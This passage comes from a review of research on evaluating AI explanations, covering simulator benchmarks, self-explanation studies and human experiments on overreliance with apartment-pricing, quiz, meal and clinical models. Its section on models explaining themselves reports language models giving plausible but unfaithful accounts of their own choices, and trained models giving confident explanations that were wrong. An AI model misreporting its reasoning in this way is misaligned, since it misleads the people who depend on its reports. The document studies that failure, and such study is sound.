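PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation, so their concepts lowered the simulator's accuracy more often than they raised it. NMF ranked first, but it works only if the classifier's numbers are never negative, so its ranking is based on two specially modified classifiers out of five. Two Gemini models produced nearly the same ranking on a smaller set of tests. This is evidence that the method is repeatable, but language models trained on similar text could share preferences that people do not have.

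One comparison suggests that simulators and people may respond differently to explanations. Methods that scored better on faithfulness metrics tended to help the simulators more, whereas Colin and colleagues found a weak and, if anything, negative relation between faithfulness scores and how much the methods helped people. The two studies used different kinds of explanation and different metrics, so the use of simulators may not explain the different results.

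### Answering from the class names

When the prompt included the real class names, explanations made no reliable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself instead of using the concepts. Poché and mostly new colleagues investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), repeating the ConSim experiment with different classifiers, more datasets and a new main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The explanation methods ranked in roughly the same order as before, with SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF above no explanation and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

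However, the margins were small. When the class names were visible, SAE beat each competing method in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average advantage was under two percentage points. Copeland's method counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a clear ranking can come from differences too small to matter to a reader.

The team then gave simulators only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's answers and no explanations. Since the classifier mislabeled about half the texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label should score about 0.5. The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would have to match 40% of its mistakes. It can do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts are hard for both.

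Suppose, for example, that a classifier sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and has learned to rely on a spurious feature, predicting "dentist" whenever a biography mentions a private practice.

| Biography | True profession | Classifier's answer | Prediction from class names alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits crowns and bridges | Dentist | Dentist | Dentist |
| Treats diabetes | Physician | Physician | Physician |
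| Transplants kidneys | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Corrects jaw deformities | Surgeon | Dentist | Dentist |
| Treats asthma in a private practice | Physician | Dentist | Physician |
| Replaces hips in a private practice | Surgeon | Dentist | Surgeon |

The simulator matches the classifier four times out of six (0.67) because both mislabel the jaw surgeon as a dentist. The simulator has learned nothing about private practices. A good explanation would raise its score to six out of six, but only if the simulator used the explanation instead of its own knowledge of medicine.

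In the real experiments, explanations changed few predictions. On average, two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. Concept explanations generally raised accuracy by only one to three points for three of the four simulators, and written reasons did not reliably help any of them. Explanations tended to make the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, less accurate. On one set of film reviews, simulators given only the class names matched the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's prediction only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its scores.

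In the real biographies, the main SAE concept for the class "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the main SVD concept included "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" and counted against the class. Yet the simulator's average score on dentists, physicians and surgeons was 0.712 with both methods.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, as the team acknowledges. But they helped most with a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful. That fits the idea that simulators don't use explanations when they can answer without them. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not generate step-by-step reasoning before answering. A more capable model might make better use of an explanation, or it might be better at the underlying task and need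 the explanation less.

### Decoding hidden class names

Hiding the class names is meant to stop simulators from answering this way. If the three professions are renamed Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, a simulator with no other information should match the classifier only a third of the time. But an explanation can reveal the names. To show this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduced a baseline in which each concept is just the name of a class. It "explains" Class_0 with the concept "dentist", which tells the simulator what Class_0 stands for but not how the classifier recognises dentists.

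In the invented example, this baseline brings the simulator back to four matches out of six. Suppose another explanation reveals only that a private practice counts strongly towards Class_0, which is what a person auditing the classifier would want to know. The simulator can use this to predict the last two biographies, but it has to guess the other four and will match about one of them. Its expected score is 0.56, so the useful explanation scores lower than the empty one.

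In the experiments, the uninformative baseline also scored best in every kind of prompt with hidden names, even those that included 20 examples of the classifier's answers. On average, it beat SAE by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8. With the names visible, it beat no explanation by only 0.2 points. Removing class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because "teeth" reveals "dentist" almost as well.

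The team recommends including a baseline like this whenever the class names are hidden, so that a method has to do better than leakage alone would. They also recommend testing more often on texts that the classifier gets wrong. In the invented example, a simulator with only the class names would match just one of the classifier's three mistakes. Researchers should use tasks that are new or difficult enough that the simulator cannot rely on what it already knows. They should test several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately. They should also repeat the test on enough samples to get stable results, and report the size of any improvement as well as its statistical significance.

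### When models explain their own answers

Language models can also explain their own behaviour in words, and these explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

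Counterfactual simulation can test such explanations, because a reader who knows the real reason for an answer should be better at predicting the model's answer to a changed question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth gave this test to people and language models. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The volunteers then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

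| Type of follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
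| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Someone guessing would get about half of these questions right. The overall gain of two points is small and could have come from chance, or from practice, since everyone saw the questions without explanations first. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence this much while barely improving accuracy could encourage overreliance outside the experiment.

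The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

Language-model judges seemed to benefit much more than the volunteers. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. These gains are not comparable with the human result, because the judges could decline to answer, which counted as an error, while the volunteers always had to guess. Much of the judges' improvement came from answering more often. For one set of follow-ups, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of questions, up from 64%, and its overall accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, but its accuracy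 on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 83% to 81%.

Averaging the published results for GPT-4's explanations gives a gain of two to three points on the questions each judge answered, close to the human gain. This estimate is rough because the judges answered different questions in the two phases and a few table entries list more correct answers than total answers, but it suggests that the scoring rule caused most of the apparent difference between judges and people.

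The judges were poor substitutes for the volunteers on individual questions. Hong and Roth report that judge and human predictions agreed 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, which matches the breakdown for the weaker judge. GPT-4.1, the more capable judge, was no closer to people, and its agreement with them averaged about 57% in both phases. On follow-ups with added background facts, its agreement fell from 66% without explanations to 48% with them.

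### Training a model to explain itself

Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve self-explanations by training models on tested examples. Their software finds an unexpected response, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The explanation was that the names had caused the error.

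The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 21,780 such explanations and Qwen3.5-397B on 33,922. They then asked five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits would change a model's behaviour. They got the correct answers by running the edits, so nobody had to judge whether an explanation sounded right.

Before training, the models' explanations did not help the simulators. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the original conversation, so following a wrong explanation made their predictions worse. A researcher who had used only one simulator would have concluded that the training worked if the simulator was weak, or that it did harm if the simulator was strong. Neither result shows whether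 the explanations would help or hurt a human reader.

A further experiment found no sign that self-explanations draw on knowledge that only the model itself has. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Self-explanations may still be useful for simpler tasks. Karvonen and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that self-explanations helped predict how models classify data in tables.

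### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers also use simulation to check descriptions of a model's internal parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 examine passages that activated a neuron in an older model and write a short description, such as "words about teeth". GPT-4 then received only the description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The description was scored by how closely the predictions followed the neuron's real activity.

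A high score shows that the description predicts when the neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the model's answer or whether a person could use the description to predict that effect or the neuron's activity. Other researchers have since applied similar descriptions to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help predict behaviour. They let Claude Opus 4.8 look up the 15 most active features at chosen points in a conversation, with a description of each, before it predicted the effect of a prompt edit. Its predictions were no better than with the conversation alone. Two other tools that describe a model's internal activity in words also failed to help. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected them. One tool's output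 included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

### Where a simulator can help and where it cannot

The strongest argument for using language models is that they make broad comparisons possible. Human studies usually test a handful of explanation methods on two or three tasks, so a result may depend on the choice of task. With a language model in place of participants, researchers can test hundreds of combinations of methods and tasks, and others can repeat the test exactly if the model remains available. The language model also keeps no memory between prompts, so researchers can test it with and without explanations without practice affecting the result.

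Researchers can also use simulators to find faults in a study before people take part. If a simulator does well with only the class names, the task may be too easy to show whether explanations help, as with Geng and colleagues' fox pictures. A baseline that leaks the class names can also show that a test gives high scores for the wrong thing. These checks are useful even if simulators and people would rank the explanation methods differently.

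A simulator's score cannot show that people understand an explanation. ConSim prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens, much of it examples and word lists, which a language model can process without getting tired or bored. In both ConSim and its replication, plain word lists generally worked better for the simulator than labels made with a language model. People might well prefer a readable label to a list such as "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london", but neither study asked them. A simulator also cannot measure how confident an explanation makes people feel, which was the largest effect on Hong and Roth's volunteers.

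Researchers could check a simulator by choosing a few explanation methods that it scores very differently and testing them with their intended users. If people rank the methods in the same order, the simulator is a reasonable way to screen similar methods for similar readers. If they don't, it can still help researchers find leaks and overly easy tasks, but they should not use it to choose which explanations to show people.

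## How people used a transparent model to price apartments

In prediction tests, people only guess a model's answer, but in ordinary use they see the answer and have to decide whether to act on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied both guessing and deciding by having 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. The four experiments appeared in 2021 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

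The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Its simpler version used two features:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Some participants saw this formula. It is the whole model, so any trouble they had with it can't be blamed on an unfaithful explanation.

### Two versions, shown or hidden

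Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula. These combinations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two-fact and eight-fact models were about equally accurate and, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, gave the same price for every apartment but one. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

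In the first experiment, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers practised on ten apartments and learned the real sale price of each. They then saw 12 new apartments. For each one, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. If $m$ is the model's price, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it, $u_a$ the participant's own estimate and $a$ the sale price, then

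$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|, \qquad \text{prediction error} = |a - u_a|$$

Low simulation error means that someone can predict the model, and low deviation means that they follow it.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected data. They expected people who saw the two-feature formula to predict the model's prices most accurately and to follow the model most closely on ordinary apartments. They also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model's large errors, but they didn't predict which group would do better, because someone who understands a model might spot its mistakes sooner or might trust it more.

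The last two apartments tested this. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Apartment 12 was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, it would be priced at $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a single occupant would hardly use.

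### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best, as expected. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the hidden eight-feature version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its prices more closely on ordinary apartments.

People would have priced apartments more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues later took from the study, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average, people with one by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. Most of the changes people made to the model's prices evidently made those prices less accurate.

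On apartment 12, where an adjustment was badly needed, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. On apartment 11, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw a formula were further from the real sale price. For both apartments, people without a model gave lower and more sensible estimates than people with one.

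A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were the same, except that the small difference in confidence disappeared. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, which is early evidence that an explanation's complexity matters.

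### Why the formula hid the mistake

A participant can predict the model's price for apartment 12 just by doing the arithmetic, but noticing that the price is absurd requires asking whether anyone would pay extra for three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The formula doesn't help with that because neither version compares bathrooms with bedrooms, so a participant who applies it correctly will get the same wrong price as the model.

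Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two further causes, information overload and anchoring. People who were busy with the formula's numbers may have overlooked the odd layout. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess at the model's price when they made their own estimate. People who knew the formula had correctly guessed that the model's price would be high. People who didn't know it had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses at its price were too low but gave them a better anchor for their own estimates.

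The third experiment offered a clue. Its 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model, then saw the model's prices and revised their own. The researchers measured each person's "weight of advice":

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the revised one. Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1,200,000 after seeing a model price of $1,500,000 has a weight of 0.5, halfway to the model. The weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature version, or when the researchers attributed the hidden version's prices to a "human expert". This time, however, people who saw a formula corrected apartment 12 as well as everyone else. They had already looked at the apartment without the formula, and the number in front of them was their own.

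The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was designed to separate the two causes. Participants did not guess the model's price, which removed that anchor. All of them used the two-feature version, and half saw a red message above each unusual apartment, pointing out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The two unusual apartments were apartment 12 and a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,140,000.

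Without the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole cause. The message led both groups to depart further from the model, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

That fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. Two multiplications and a subtraction are not much information, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload". The message also told people to use the layout in their estimates, which goes beyond drawing attention to it. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, but a real system would need a program to detect unusual inputs. That program would miss some and raise false alarms about others, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

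The formula still helped people who were looking for flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed apartment 12 by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. An auditor can look for likely failures in the same way, but someone pricing one apartment after another has no reason to. The researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, though they did not test this.

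### Following good advice and following bad advice

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. The share of *all* outputs that people accept is a poor substitute, because it also counts correct outputs, which people are usually right to accept.

Suppose a bank's model gives the right yes-or-no advice on 80 of 100 loan applications. A loan officer reviews them with and without explanations.

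| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Overreliance rose from 40% to 70% with explanations, and accuracy improved only because correct advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Reporting only the last row would therefore make the explanations look helpful. If the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer and the model is right only half the time, people with the same habits will make 70 correct decisions without explanations and 60 with them.

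The officer would also have made 80 correct decisions on the original applications just by copying the model. In the apartment study, people relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments and too much for apartment 12.

### What quiz experts and novices gained

People who know a subject should find it easier to reject bad advice about it. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compared people with different levels of knowledge in the quiz experiment where novices trusted the computer too much. The clues in each question run from obscure to easy, and a player who interrupts earns ten points for a right answer and loses five for a wrong one.

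The players' computer teammate searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the clues so far. It could show its top ten answers with scores, passages from the matching documents, or the question with the matching words highlighted. Players saw a random combination of these, or none. Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 Mechanical Turk workers.

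Highlights improved experts' accuracy most, while the passages helped novices most. Experts did even better with both, but novices did not, possibly because they had too much to read while the question was still being revealed. Novices answered much later than experts without help, but at about the same point with it, though less accurately.

The passages worked well when they made an answer easy to check. One question described an essay by a man who had refused to pay a poll tax, and the passage shown with it said that Thoreau had refused to pay his because he opposed slavery and the Mexican-American War. Three experts who saw the passage named *Civil Disobedience* before the question was half over, while no expert without it answered correctly before the 72% point.

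Experts also rejected some good advice. The computer correctly suggested Copernicus for a passage that mentioned a preface "not actually by him", but three experts gave other answers. Explanations can also cause such underreliance, which measuring only overreliance would miss.

The experts played against one another, while the novices played alone. Some of the difference in how the two groups used the computer's help may therefore have come from competition rather than knowledge.

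### Human and model together

A bank whose model makes 80 correct decisions has little reason to pay an officer to make 78, unless it needs a person to be accountable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. They noted that earlier studies usually reported that explanations improved people's decisions, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting loan defaults. But the models in those studies were considerably more accurate than the people, who would have done better still by copying the model.

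Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time, and workers earned a bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, so copying the model wasn't enough.

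One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, most explanations were words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. On all three tasks, every group with help from the model did better on average than either people or the model alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. People who also saw LIME's highlights for the model's answer were right on 88% of the beer reviews, and explanations written by a person did no better.

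This average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the loan officer. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by five points when the model was wrong. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing obvious errors taught them to be more careful.

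They also tried explaining the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often on those examples, as intended, but they didn't become significantly more accurate overall. A person who doubts the model's answer still has to find the right one, which is easy with two options and harder with the four in each logic question.

The comparison with confidence scores is the most useful part of this study. People could already tell when to be careful from a single number, which takes much less time to read than an explanation. Researchers who compare explanations only with a bare answer, or with no model at all, can credit explanations with a benefit that a confidence score would have provided.

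### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggested that people rarely read each explanation critically and instead decide whether to follow the system based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people use them.

They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, which interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think, as a checklist does. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

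Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three think-first designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These are the results for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
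| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed despite this improvement. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's suggestions in general, not just better at telling good ones from bad ones.

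Participants also found the designs that made them think first more complex. Those who said they trusted the AI or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily pick the one that encourages the most overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that the designs would mainly help people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Only people high in this trait improved significantly on the complete task when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11% correct. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence of unequal benefit is fairly weak.

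### Making the answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. People weigh the work of doing the task themselves, or of checking the AI's answer, against what they gain by getting it right. An explanation saves little work on an easy task, but on a hard one, a clear explanation can make checking much easier than starting from scratch, so people can be expected to use it.

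Their experiments supported this. On harder tasks, people used the explanations, and they followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only its prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers. People were also willing to give up some of their pay for an AI's help on a harder task, or for an AI with clearer explanations.

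The same reasoning may explain some of the earlier results. Judging a beer review took people about 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save them very little time. The passage about Thoreau let players check an answer they might not have remembered. The apartment formula let people check the model's arithmetic, which was never wrong, but it gave them no quick way to check whether the price was realistic. A list of recent sales of similar apartments might have given them one.

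A persuasive explanation can make an answer seem easy to check when it isn't. An explanation helps people check an answer only if some part of it would look different if the answer were wrong. Highlighted words often don't meet this condition, because software that wrongly labels a mostly negative review as positive can still highlight a few enthusiastic phrases in it.

### How general these results are

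In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 papers reporting experiments with users. They searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction up to May 2025, kept 74 of the 853 papers they found, and added 33 by following citations.

Most of the experiments on acceptance found, as Bansal and colleagues did, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice. Acceptance alone doesn't show whether the advice was good. Few experiments measured whether people caught errors, and their results conflict. Lee and Chew found that counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople, but Rader and colleagues found that explanations did less to help people check whether a system's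 output was correct.

Only a small share of the papers measured how well people did the task, and those results conflict too. Some experiments found that people performed better with explanations. Others found no improvement or a decline, which the researchers attributed to causes such as information overload and confirmation bias. Reinhard and colleagues categorized these findings but did not combine them statistically, so their review can't provide an average effect. It does show that explanations neither always cause overreliance nor reliably prevent it.

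Some of the conflict comes from treating different outcomes as the same thing. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who reviewed 73 papers and found that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but not interchangeable. The first apartment experiment alone counts as a success for transparency if the outcome is predicting the model, a null result if it is following the model's prices for ordinary apartments, and a failure if it is correcting the model's price for apartment 12.

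Researchers disagree about the other causes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* discusses a survey by Rong and colleagues, who mainly blame differences in how studies measure their results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of the inconsistencies come from differences in participants' knowledge. It recommends repeating existing studies with other groups of people and testing what they know about the subject, AI and data analysis, because most studies rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. The quiz results support this second explanation, but both could be right.

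The kind of model may matter as well. Many of the experiments in the review by Reinhard and colleagues used mock-ups instead of working AI systems so that researchers could control the errors. The apartment model's large error was also predictable, since anyone who studied the formula could see that it overvalued bathrooms. Reinhard and colleagues note that language models can produce persuasive text containing invented facts, a kind of error that these older experiments did not cover and that readers could not predict from a short formula.

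Nearly all the participants in the apartment, review and meal experiments were crowd workers who had little at stake beyond a few dollars. Clinicians and fraud analysts know more about their cases and are held responsible for their mistakes, which could make them more careful, but they also have less time to study each explanation.

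## Testing explanations with clinicians and fraud analysts

A doctor might immediately recognise bad medical reasoning, whereas a crowd worker pricing apartments knows little that could contradict the model. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review catches a model's mistakes.

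### Biased advice on acute respiratory failure

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they took an online survey of nine short case descriptions, or vignettes. Each described a real patient hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians separately assessed whether each of three diseases was the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Accuracy was the share of these assessments that were correct.

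The first two vignettes came without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for each disease, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that each rating was based on, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. The last vignette replaced the AI with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

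Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time at baseline. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives these results:

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the biased models. Clinicians using those models were 2.3 points more accurate with heatmaps than without (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point gain would recover less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased models. The heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used them to tell good advice from bad, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased models.

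A loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong assessment for every three patients. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. A patient wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia may receive unnecessary antibiotics while the real cause goes untreated.

### Why the heatmaps did not give the bias away

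The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and was surprised by the result. She explains in Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

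A clinician who sees a bright patch over bone must realise that the model is using the bone, that bone density is a clue to age, and that the pneumonia rating may therefore reflect the patient's age. The students in the husky experiment had an easier job because they only had to recognise snow. Their task was also to explain how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians' task was to diagnose a patient, and a clinician who already suspects pneumonia has little reason to ask how the model reached the same result.

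The baseline vignettes always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparisons with baseline, but not the comparison between the groups with and without heatmaps. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and the researchers noted that other kinds of clinicians might understand the explanations better.

### Specialists who read images

Some studies have found that explanations help specialists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from an AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less encouraging study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with SmoothGrad saliency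 maps as explanations.

| Specialists | AI alone | AI with explanations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% | Yes |
| Dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on patients with the disease and on patients without it. Both groups of radiologists detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. Individual results varied a lot among the dermatologists, of whom 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The neurosurgeons went from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with it, so nearly all of their improvement came from the AI's answer.

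Radiologists can check a highlighted lesion by looking at it, which may be why explanations helped them. Participants in the JAMA study could not check for the age bias by looking at a particular spot. The neurosurgeons' result suggests that visually checking the highlighted area is not always enough, although the neurosurgeons had less room to improve.

These averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. Such a study can show that explanations help people accept good advice, but it cannot detect overreliance. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only the standard model, they would have reported a gain of 4.4 points and no harm.

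### Eight versions of the same explanation

Fraud analysts usually work with tables of facts about a payment. A standard explanation for these is the Shapley value, the average over every possible order that SHAP calculates for each feature. The earlier credit example took for granted that the model could give a score from income alone. In practice, a model needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the missing ones, and versions of Shapley values differ in how they do it. Formally, for a case $x$ with $d$ features,

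$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_x(S)\bigr]$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the software fills in the rest, and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

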